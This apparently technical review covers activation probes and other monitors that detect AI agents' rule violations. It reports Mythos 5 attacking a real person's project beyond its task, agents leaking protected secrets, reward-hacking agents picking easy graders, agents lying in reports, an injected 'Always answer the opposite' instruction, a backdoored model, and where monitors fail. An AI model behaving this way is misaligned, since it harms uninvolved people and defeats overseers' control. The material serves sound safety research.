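During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by a real person who was not involved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation and added information that the target was a real, unrelated person. As they added more, the model more often said, when asked separately, that attacking would cause harm and was outside its task, but its rate of harmful action did not fall. Most of the other models tested also frequently took actions that they called harmful when asked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the harmful runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often wrote, on invalid grounds,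 that the target was simulated, and the researchers suggest that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. The researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect how the models chose their actions.

### Outweighed or never retrieved

If a model can correctly restate its constraints or say whether an action is harmful when asked separately, that doesn't show it had retrieved this information when it acted. The question itself may trigger the retrieval, as with the contents of the boxes in Tang and colleagues' study.

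Letting a model reason first can sharply reduce violations. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) told models to recommend only peer-reviewed journal articles. GPT-5.2 broke this rule 74.8 percent of the time without reasoning, often by naming conference papers, and 13.2 percent of the time with reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 66.0 to 26.0 percent. Reasoning gives the model a chance to recall where a paper appeared, so the drop fits the view that the fact was available but inactive. However, reasoning may also have increased the rule's influence, and the models' other errors changed too.

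In other cases, the relevant fact seems to have been active. In some of the harmful runs in Järviniemi and colleagues' study, the model reasoned about harm, and in the precedent study an agent paid a refund that it had just judged to be a violation. But when the model reasoned about harm, it often also stated that the target was simulated. If it was relying on that statement, its state was wrong when it acted, even though it could give the correct answer elsewhere. This would technically be a state failure, but the pressure to finish the task may have produced the wrong state, which better memory would not prevent.

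These cases show that models can break rules without having lost the relevant information. The broader state hypothesis could still be true, because the right fact may have been inactive, or a wrong one active, when the model made its choice.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing an agent that must not edit locked files while a user presses it to finish a job:

1. Train a probe for "this file is locked" on runs without the user's pressure. Use state edits to confirm that the probe's direction affects whether the agent edits the file.
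2. Add the pressure and collect runs in which the agent edits a locked file. Read the probe just before the agent commits to the edit, without asking it anything.
3. Set the component along the probe's direction to its average value in runs where the agent left a locked file alone, using Stolfo and colleagues' formula. Leave the text unchanged and let the agent continue.

If the probe finds no sign of the lock in step 2 and the agent stops editing the file in step 3, the fact was probably inactive. If the probe already shows the lock at its normal strength, the agent had the right fact and either misapplied the rule (an application failure) or gave it too little weight (a priority failure). Removing the user's pressure should prevent only the priority failure. The researchers would also need to repeat step 3 with random directions of the same length, and with the "locked" direction on unlocked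 files, to check that the intervention doesn't just disrupt the agent or make it avoid editing files in general.

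## Monitors that read states or coming violations from activations

A probe for "this file is locked" could also run while an agent works, so that software can block a forbidden edit or alert a person before it happens. Researchers have tried two designs. A *state monitor* decodes facts from the activations, and ordinary code then checks those facts against the rule. Researchers train a *violation probe* on runs in which a model did or didn't break a rule, so that it predicts violations directly from the activations.

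### What each design can miss

Suppose an agent must not edit locked files and is about to edit the budget file. A state monitor takes the activations at the words about that file and outputs "the budget is locked". An agent that obeys the rule would represent the same fact, so this output alone is not a warning. To produce a warning, code has to compare the decoded fact with something else.

A monitor could decode from the agent's activations whether a file is locked, and code could compare that with the agent's proposed action. If the monitor decodes "locked" and the agent is about to edit the file, the code blocks the edit. But if the agent wrongly represents the file as unlocked, the monitor decodes "unlocked" and the code allows the edit.

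The code could instead compare the fact with a trusted record of the locks. This shows when the agent has lost track of a lock, but it misses every violation the agent commits while its state is correct. The table assumes that the monitor decodes the model's state accurately.

| Cause of the violation | Decoded facts compared with a trusted record | Proposed action compared with decoded facts | Violation probe |
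|---|---|---|---|
| State failure | Detects it | Misses it | Depends on the training examples |
| Application failure | Misses it | Detects it | Depends on the training examples |
| Priority failure | Misses it | Detects it | Depends on the training examples |
| Missing information | Detects it if the record has the fact | Misses it | Misses it unless the prompt contains a clue |

A developer with a trusted record could check the action against it, as Wu and Gong's Sentinel does, and block a violation without reading the activations. A state monitor is therefore most useful when the facts appear only in text that ordinary code can't interpret reliably.

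A violation probe takes the activations at one or more tokens and outputs a single score. Its developers need many labelled violations, but not a list of facts or a formal version of the rule. The score doesn't identify the cause of a violation, and the probe may rely on anything that accompanied violations in its training data. Heo and colleagues trained probes on some types of instruction and found them little better than guessing on a new type. A detector like Cao and colleagues', which registers an illegal Othello move after the model has received it, is also too late to prevent the move.

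### Linking names to facts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built the part of a state monitor that decodes states from activations. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the monitor should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). To do this, it has to find the names and jobs and match each job to the right person. The researchers used Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer language model from 2023.

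The monitor works in three steps:

1. **Find the names and attributes.** Each category, such as jobs, has one direction in the activations for every possible value. The direction for "nurse" is the average activation for nurses minus the average over all jobs. At each token, the probe outputs the value whose direction matches best, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. **Measure which tokens belong together.** Earlier work had found that the activations at "Greg" are roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a *binding vector*, which marks Greg as the first person. The activations at "nurse" contain a corresponding binding vector. For two tokens with activations *z*ₛ and *z*ₜ, the monitor computes *d* = *z*ₛᵀ *U* *S*² *U*ᵀ *z*ₜ, where *U* holds 50 directions that carry this binding information and *S* holds their weights.
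3. **Assign the attributes.** Each attribute goes to the name with the highest *d*.

To find the 50 directions, Feng and colleagues took a text about two people and shifted the binding vectors to their midpoint, so that the model could do no better than chance at matching each person to a country. They then calculated which small changes to the activations at a name and a country would together make the right answer more likely. The directions with the largest joint effect make up *U*.

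The researchers confirmed with a state edit that the model uses these directions. When they swapped this component of the activations between two names, the model swapped the two people's countries in its answers. The swap also worked in texts about three people, although the directions came from texts about two.

The researchers trained the probes on template sentences and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They compared the decoded facts with the model's own answers to questions about the text. In the table, overlap is the number of correct facts divided by the number of distinct facts across the decoded and true lists.

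| Text | Decoded: all six facts right | Decoded: overlap | Answers: all six facts right | Answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, injected instruction | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories, injected instruction | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, injected instruction | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
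| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

The monitor decoded all six facts for only 55 percent of the English stories, but most of the faulty lists were nearly right. Their average overlap was (0.90 − 0.55)/0.45, or about 0.78. One missing fact gives an overlap of 5/6 (0.83) and one wrong fact gives 5/7 (0.71), so a typical faulty list had about one error. Such an error would often not affect a rule that depends on a single fact.

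The links between names and attributes matter as much as the attributes. Replacing *U* with 50 random directions reduced overlap on the templates to 0.33. A monitor that found every attribute but assigned half of them to the wrong person would also score 0.33, because three of the nine distinct facts would be correct.

### Correct facts behind wrong answers

The last four rows of the table show what happened when Feng and colleagues made the model answer wrongly. For the injected instruction, they put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. For the backdoor, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts.

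The injected instruction made the model's answers much worse but hardly changed the facts the monitor decoded. The backdoored model never answered correctly, yet the decoded facts overlapped substantially with the true ones. This result is weaker than the injection result because the monitor decoded a complete and correct list for only 9 percent of the texts.

These wrong answers are unlikely to come from misreading the text. But the monitor reads activations at the words that state the facts, before the model has to answer. Those facts may not have been active when the model chose its answer, so the results don't fully separate application and priority failures from failed retrieval.

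A third test used texts that state the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The decoded links were biased, but much less so than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that stereotypes affect both how the model links the facts and how it answers questions about them. A monitor that checks actions against the decoded facts would inherit the errors in the links.

A trusted model that reads the text can be a strong alternative to probes. Before the backdoor training, the same model answered all the questions correctly for 40 percent of the Spanish stories, while the probes got them all right for 9 percent after the training. The probes are most useful when no trusted model can answer as accurately from the text.

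The monitor would also have to cover much more before it could supervise an agent. It can identify only the names, countries, jobs and foods on its lists, which have 14 to 60 values per category. When the text mentioned three people, *d* did not clearly separate the second from the third.

The facts in these texts never change, but an agent's files may be locked and unlocked many times. In a left-to-right model, the activations at "Laos" can't reflect a later sentence in which Alice moves to Peru, so the monitor would probably report both countries. Reading the final state at the last token may not work either, because Tang and colleagues found no complete inventory there.

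### Predicting a leak before the agent writes

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a violation probe on agents that hold a secret. In each episode, an agent reads a file containing a protected value, such as a software credential, and writes a short status report. Its operator has told it never to share the value outside that file. Another agent asks for the value over up to 20 rounds. Qwen3-32B leaked it in 38 of the 89 test episodes and refused throughout the other 51.

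The agent calls the language model many times in an episode. Before each call produces any text, the probe computes

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

from the activations *h* at the last token of the prompt, with learned weights *w* and a constant *b*. Raghav set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 5 percent of calls in control episodes, where the other agent never asked for the value.

On the test episodes, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC compares only calls from the same scenario and round, so the tendency of leaks to come early does not inflate it. The probe flagged 31 of the 38 leaking calls (82 percent) and 5.5 percent of calls in the episodes where the agent never leaked.

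The test episodes were new, but their scenarios had also appeared in training. In a separate evaluation, Raghav held out each of the six scenarios in turn, training the probe on the other five and testing it on the one held out. The AUROC was still 0.96. All six scenarios share one task template, so the probe might do much worse on a different kind of task.

Most of this performance doesn't require activations. Raghav trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the frequencies of words and word pairs, on the same labelled calls. Its only input was the latest message in the prompt, with the secret masked, and it reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the test episodes. The probe scored 0.02 higher, which was within the margin of error. On unseen scenarios the probe scored 0.035 higher, with an interval that just excluded zero.

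Jev, a commercial model that Raghav used as a monitor without training it on the task, scored 0.75. At a similar false-alarm rate, it caught 10 of the 38 leaking calls. The probe's advantage over Jev therefore comes mostly from the labelled examples. Unlike the probe, the text classifier works on models whose activations a company can't access.

The second model, gpt-oss-20b, writes private reasoning before it answers. A probe that took the highest score over the reasoning tokens reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the test episodes and caught 14 of 26 leaking calls. A probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.82 and caught 8. With so few leaks, the difference in AUROC could be due to chance.

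The secrets in Raghav's study were exact strings, so a simple filter on the output would have caught every leak. An early warning would be most useful for reworded or encoded leaks, which the study did not test.

The leaks are evidence about why agents break rules. Raghav pooled the Qwen3-32B test leaks with those from 95 further episodes, for a total of 77 leaks. In 51 of them, the agent had refused or hedged before it leaked. An agent that has just cited the operator's rule has probably not lost track of which value is secret. A priority failure is more likely, although the agent may have failed to retrieve the rule at the moment it leaked. In either case, a state monitor that correctly decoded "this value is secret" would have given no warning unless it also saw the proposed output.

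### What the training examples teach a probe

The probe and the word classifier scored close to each other, so it is unclear what a violation probe learns. A similar problem affects probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length alone could reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation, so a high score there doesn't require any information from the model.

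Kale and Vishwanath trained probes to detect injections, adding two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same conversations without the injection, and ordinary text formatted like an injection. Across six models, this reduced the false alarm rate from 41–80 percent to 4–27 percent on conversations without an injection, and from over 90 percent to 3–16 percent on the harmless look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91 percent for probes trained without the new examples. The probes were less dependable in new applications, where detection varied with the model and the threshold.

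For Raghav's probe, the corresponding harmless example is a disclosure that the operator permits. Raghav first replayed the saved prompts from calls that leaked the value, with the rule changed to allow sharing, and the probe's median score did not change. But those prompts still contained the agent's earlier refusals, so Raghav also ran new episodes in which the agent could share the value from the start. The table shows how many of the calls that disclosed the value scored above the alarm threshold when the other agent asked for it straight away.

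| When the agent disclosed the value | Sharing forbidden | Sharing permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after reading it | 45 of 46 (98%) | 35 of 36 (97%) |
| At another time | 19 of 31 (61%) | 24 of 73 (33%) |

Right after the agent reads the value, the probe flags nearly every disclosure, whether or not it breaks a rule, so it seems to detect mostly the coming disclosure rather than the violation. It does detect more than the fact that the agent has just read the file, since that fact alone gives an AUROC of 0.83 on the development episodes, compared with the probe's 0.96.

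The gap in the second row may mean that the probe also detects something about the violation. It may also reflect the other agent's persistence, because the agents in the permitted episodes shared the value without resisting. To separate these explanations, researchers would need episodes in which the agent resists a request that the rule allows.

A probe that predicts an act can still be useful if something else decides whether the act is allowed. For example, software could hold a flagged call until it has checked the drafted output against the operator's permissions. Raghav recommends sending flagged calls to a reviewer with different information, because a second check on the same input did not detectably improve the results.

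### How early a warning can come

Raghav trained separate probes to predict leaks at different distances, using the Qwen3-32B development episodes:

| Question for the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Will this call leak? | 0.96 |
| Will the next call leak? | 0.75 |
| Will the agent leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 |
| Will the agent ever leak in this episode? | 0.53 |

The warning is reliable only immediately before the leak. A better probe might be somewhat more accurate earlier in an episode, but there is probably a limit, because when Raghav restarted episodes from the same point, they often ended differently. If an agent might still either leak or refuse, its activations can at best show how likely a leak is.

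*LLMs Encode Their Failures* shows a similar decline within single answers. In this work, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or programming problem, using activations from the last few tokens of the prompt. They compared the probes with a classifier based on the words in the question and another based only on its length. These are the mathematics results for three models, with gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning:

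| Model | Problems solved | Probe AUROC | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

(The Qwen models gave one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token. For gpt-oss-20b, the outcome is a majority vote over five answers.)

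The probe usually beats the text classifiers, though question length alone beats the probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe becomes less accurate as the model reasons more, probably because more of the computation happens after the activations are read. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at the highest level of reasoning, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe can't use.

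The last figures are less precise than they look, because each AUROC is an average over three benchmarks and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. At the highest level of reasoning, gpt-oss-20b solved 93.3 percent of these, so a third of the average AUROC depends on the two questions it failed. But a larger set of 2,975 competition questions supports the trend, with the correlation between predicted and actual success rates falling from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high reasoning.

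On one mathematics benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose a model for each question, and matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70 percent lower cost.

These results suggest another explanation for a violation probe's success, although failing to solve a problem doesn't break a rule. If a model breaks rules more often on hard tasks, a probe that recognises hard tasks will seem to predict violations. The same distortion affects the share of violations attributed to a wrong state. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the activations even encode how hard a question is for human students, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A fair test would therefore compare tasks of similar difficulty, as Raghav did by comparing calls from the same scenario and round.

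### Combining activations with the agent's situation

*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. It combines an internal signal with information about the agent's situation, because an agent inclined to cheat can do so only when it has the chance. The main test was a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader.

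They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. At each step, their monitor used three kinds of information:

- **An activation score** between 0 and 1 from a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features, trained to tell the ordinary model from the one trained only on reward hacking.
- **The entropy of the next token**, −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*) over all possible tokens *v*, which is high when the model is uncertain.
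- **The context**, including the step number, the previous action, the reasoning budget and whether the game currently offered a way to cheat.

A logistic regression combined these to predict the agent's next action. For bad actions, which include invalid and counterproductive ones, the activation score alone reached an AUROC of 0.565, entropy alone reached 0.601, and all the information together reached 0.667. For explicit cheating, which most clearly broke the task's intent, the activation score alone reached 0.769 and all the information together reached 0.756. Context therefore helped predict bad actions in general but did not improve the ranking for explicit cheating.

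The activation score was also a poor guide to which model cheated most:

| Reward-hacking share of the training data | Average activation score | Steps on which the agent chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The model trained only on reward hacking had the highest score but rarely cheated, while the model with the lowest score cheated more than twice as often. (Wilhelm and Kao give an overall cheating rate of 45 percent for the 50 percent mixture. This seems to count each action under two labels, because the rates in the table add up to about 184 actions across the five models, the number in their prediction test.)

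These differences complicate the AUROC of 0.769, which pools steps from all five models. The 50 percent mixture produced about 137 of the 184 cheating actions but only 609 of the 7,322 steps. A detector that flagged every step by this model, and no others, would catch 74 percent of the cheating and flag 6.6 percent of the remaining steps. Its AUROC would be

½ × (1 + 0.74 − 0.066) ≈ 0.84.

Knowing only which model was running would thus predict cheating better than the monitor did. A company that deploys a single model needs a monitor that can distinguish between that model's steps.

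There is some evidence that the activation score can do this. Within the 50 percent mixture, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 at one reasoning budget, but this is the best result from several settings and covers only 39 cheating actions. Subtracting the reward-hacking direction from the activations also reduced cheating in selected settings, so the direction seems to influence the agent's actions as well as distinguish the models.

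## From a probe score to a usable alarm

Whoever runs a monitor has to choose a threshold, deal with every alarm and still get useful work out of the agent. A detector with a high AUROC may not let them do all three.

### How many alarms are right

Raghav's probe caught 82 percent of leaking calls at a threshold set to flag 5 percent of harmless ones. Suppose a company runs a monitor with these rates on an agent that breaks a rule in one call out of 100. Over 10,000 calls:

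- 100 calls break the rule, and the monitor flags 82 of them.
- 9,900 calls are harmless, and the monitor flags 495 of them.

Only 82 of the 577 alarms are right, or about 14 percent. If the agent breaks the rule in one call out of 1,000, the figure falls below 2 percent. For half of the alarms to be right at the original violation rate, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent without missing any more violations.

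In Raghav's test episodes, 24 percent of the flagged calls were real leaks. This share is higher than 14 percent because the episodes were designed to provoke leaks, and about 2 percent of all calls leaked. Most real agents probably break rules less often.

### False alarms over a whole task

An agent may make dozens of calls in one task. If a monitor flags each harmless call with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* calls is

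1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the false-alarm rate per call, *p*, is 5 percent and calls are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent over 5 calls, 40 percent over 10 and 64 percent over 20. To keep that chance at 5 percent over 20 calls, *p* would have to be about 0.26 percent.

False alarms tend to cluster, so they affect fewer episodes than independent alarms would. The median episode in which Raghav's agent never leaked had 23 scored calls. Independent false alarms on 5 percent of calls would have affected about 69 percent of such episodes, but the actual share was 59 percent. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only sends a call to a reviewer, but not if it stops the agent.

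Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, chosen so that only about one in twenty harmless episodes had an alarm. It caught 21 percent of leaking calls, down from 82 percent. This result is optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes. A threshold chosen on the training episodes to meet the same target raised alarms in 29 percent of the harmless test episodes.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

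AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose 8 percent of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92 percent score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5 percent of harmless cases is higher than every harmful case's score, so it catches none of them.

Something similar happened when Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors with thresholds fixed in advance. Gao used four settings:

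- **Models Under Pressure:** does a user's message concern a high-stakes situation?
- **LASR:** will a small Llama model refuse a request?
- **AgentDojo:** will an agent carry out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a tool's output?
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** will an agent working in a browser fail its task?

In each setting, Gao trained one monitor on the visible text, one on activations and one on both. Gao then used a separate set of harmless cases to choose the thresholds.

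If Gao sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases, *m* must be at least 59 to give 95 percent confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 5 percent. The rate can exceed 5 percent only if all *m* cases missed the top 5 percent of harmless scores. The probability of that is at most 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 0.05 when *m* reaches 59. A limit of 10 percent requires 29 cases at the same confidence level. Several calls from the same task don't count as independent cases.

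| Setting | AUROC, text | AUROC, text and activations | Caught at the 5% threshold, text | Caught at the 5% threshold, text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.94 | 0.96 | 38% | 64% |
| LASR | 0.90 | 0.93 | 61% | 72% |
| AgentDojo | 0.79 | 0.80 | 5% | 3% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.85 | 0.87 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. In LASR, the combined monitor caught more refusals than the text monitor, with about half the false alarms (2.4 percent instead of 4.7). The gain remained when Gao removed test requests that also appeared in the training data. In Models Under Pressure, the text monitor used only the words in the message, so a stronger text monitor might have narrowed the gap. At the 10 percent threshold, the gains shrank to 8 and 4 percentage points, and the 8-point gain could be due to chance.

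AgentDojo is the closest of the four to a monitor for rule-breaking. Gao ran each case ten times and counted it as unsafe if the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The monitor caught an unsafe case if it flagged any of those runs. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.92 on single runs, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5 percent threshold.

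The main AgentDojo monitors, which read the last token, had a different problem, which was too many false alarms. Thresholds meant to give a 10 percent false alarm rate gave 18.7 percent for the activation monitor and 20 percent for the combined one. The text monitor also reached 20 percent, so reading activations was not the cause. The test tasks probably differed from the ones used to set the thresholds, since otherwise there would have been only about a 0.2 percent chance of a rate of 18.7 percent or higher. The test also had slightly fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set for it.

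ST-WebAgentBench provided only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold, too few even for a target false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Gao's procedure therefore never raised an alarm there, which gave it a false-alarm rate of zero. Without Gao's explanation, that rate would have looked like a success.

No monitor met Gao's target of catching 80 percent of cases at both thresholds. Training for a high AUROC may be part of the reason. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor for low false-alarm rates instead. Its AUROC was lower than the original monitor's (0.918 versus 0.934), but at the 10 percent threshold it caught more refusals (81 percent versus 78) with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5 percent threshold did worse than the original.

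### What activations can add to the text

There is also a limit on what any probe can contribute. Let *O* be everything the model has read so far, including its own earlier output, and let *A* be its activations at that point. The model's weights are fixed, so *A* = *f*(*O*) for some function *f*. Any alarm rule *h* based on the activations is then also a rule based on the text:

*h*(*A*) = *h*(*f*(*O*)).

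The activations therefore contain no information about the outcome *Y* beyond what the full input contains (*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0). Gao calls this the information ceiling. So the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible probe.

Real text monitors perform worse than the best possible one. The model has already done a large computation on the text, and the result may be easy to read from the activations but hard for a separate classifier to reproduce. That computation also uses facts the model learned in training, which a text monitor may lack. A probe can therefore outperform a text monitor in practice, but only because reading the activations is easier or takes less compute than working from the text.

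This limits the claim that a probe reveals hidden knowledge. If a probe beats a text monitor that sees the model's full input, the monitor failed to infer something from the text that was easy to read from the model's activations. The model need not have any private evidence. When the monitor can't see part of the input, such as the agent's private reasoning, the activations can contain information that is missing from the visible text, and the study should state what it withheld.

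*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compared probes and text monitors on four open-weight agents. The two versions of each task differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy, that determined whether the agent was authorised to take a critical action. The table gives the AUROC for predicting an unauthorised action.

| When the monitor reads | Probe | Trained text classifier | Language model reading the agent's reasoning |
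|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent sees the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Just before the action, compared with all other actions | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Just before the action, compared with the same action when authorised | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

(The language model scored only about a third of the cases.)

The probe was slightly ahead at the earliest point, when no monitor was accurate enough to be useful. Just before the action, the text monitors did as well as the probe or better. The probe's clearest advantage was speed, at less than a tenth of a second per action compared with 33 seconds for the language model.

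Fayyazi and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would lie about a violation in its final report. When they told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the probe reached 0.81 and the language model 0.65. A text classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.78, and the probe's lead over the classifier could be due to chance, so the result does not clearly show hidden knowledge.

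A very high score may reflect how researchers built the test. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied an agent that reads screenshots of websites. Their probe separated ordinary pages from pages with a malicious banner almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's text with random characters, the probe did not reliably score the malicious banner higher than the scrambled one, so it may mostly have detected that a banner was there. The comparison used only 20 pairs, however, and could have missed a moderate difference.

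### New rules, longer prompts and updated models

A monitor will encounter cases unlike its training examples. Heo and colleagues' probes failed on new types of instruction, but Fayyazi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.81 on types of task absent from their probe's training data, such as data exports or access grants. Those tasks had more in common than the instruction types did, since the question in each was whether someone had authorised the action.

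The same probe failed on AgentDojo when attackers signed their instructions in the user's name. Fayyazi and colleagues explain that the agent treated the action as authorised, so its activations gave no sign of a violation. If so, the probe missed the violation because of a state failure in the agent. The researchers then refitted the probe on 29 AgentDojo tasks and used it to intervene on 68 new ones. The attack success rate fell from 11.7 to 5.7 percent for Gemma-4 and from 28.5 to 17.5 percent for gpt-oss.

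Their own tasks seem to have produced mostly the opposite kind of error. A separate probe measured how well the deciding fact could be decoded at the moment of the violation. The index was 0.94 for Muse, 0.81 for Qwen3.8 and 0.69 for Gemma-4, so most violations by these three agents look like application or priority failures. For gpt-oss it was 0.03, so either the agent had lost the fact or the probe could not read it.

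Detectors for harmful requests and deception also transfer unevenly. The probes in Schwarz (2026), *The Entanglement Wall*, blocked at least 95 percent of successful attacks on three models, but also blocked 60 to 68 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a collection built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single deception probe improved AUROC by 0.03, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.11. The 0.11 is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted a probe to a few directions that seemed likely to transfer. This closed 78 percent of the gap to a probe trained on the new data in one test and 25 percent in another.

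A probe trained on short prompts can fail on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that were often close to a million tokens long. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99 percent of the attacks, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 44 percent of harmless prompts, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm, as every extra call is in a long task. The probe they selected averaged over short windows of text and took the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless prompts.

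Kramár and colleagues then used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the rest, about 8 percent, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the differences were within wide margins of error. It cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as sending every case to the language model. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

Unlike a text monitor, which can move from one model to another unchanged, a probe depends on the activations of one model, and even an update to that model can make it unreliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, updated the models and tested the same probes again. Storing the weights with less numerical precision did little harm to the probes. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private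 information degraded most.

New probes trained on the updated activations recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the information had usually survived. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it. But success meant only that it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, so an operator would still have to check the alarm threshold.

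### When acting on an alarm does harm

Even a correct alarm helps only if the response to it works. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from the text when an agent was about to fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When this model predicted failure, their system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, this lowered one agent's success rate from 64 to at most 38.5 percent.

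Interrupting an agent can rescue a task that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful tasks that it spoils, the change in the success rate is

*p* *r* − (1 − *p*) *d*.

The intervention therefore helps only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a trial of 50 household tasks, *r* was about 12 percent and *d* about 56 percent, so at least 82 percent of tasks had to be failing already. About 89 percent were, and the intervention helped. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best method raised success by 2.8 percentage points. The same trade-off applies to a monitor for rule violations, although a company may accept several spoiled tasks to prevent one serious violation.

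Fayyazi and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. When their probe flagged an action, they had the agent write that step again while they steered its activations towards continuations without a violation. Doing this once looked very effective for Gemma-4, since violations at that step fell from 41 to 5.5 percent. But when they let the agent carry on for six more steps, 70 percent of the prevented violations happened anyway. They got better results by checking every action:

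| Agent | Runs with a violation, without and with the monitor | Authorised tasks completed, without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 68% → 15% | 100% → 94% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 5% | 96.5% → 91.5% |
| Muse | 38% → 17% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss | 77% → 63% | 94% → 92.5% |

In another version, the system asked an approver about every flagged action after the first. Violations by Gemma-4 fell from 70 to 9 percent, and the model completed all its authorised tasks. But the approver was a program that applied the correct permission rule, so these results are partly due to the approver.

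The runs in the table began just before a point where the agent had originally broken the rule. In ordinary runs, the agents broke the rule in only 2 to 13 percent of episodes after seeing the deciding fact, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. At the same false-alarm rate, a language model reading the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations at a single step as the probe did.

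### What a fair trial would measure

A state-based monitor has to compete with monitors that use only the text and the agent's actions, and some of these are good. *VIGIL* (2026) turns an agent's written instructions into formal rules and checks its actions against them. It caught 69 of 72 runs with a violation and flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones. Some misses came from steps hidden inside a script, which left no trace in the record of actions. A state-based monitor might do better there if the agent represents what the script does.

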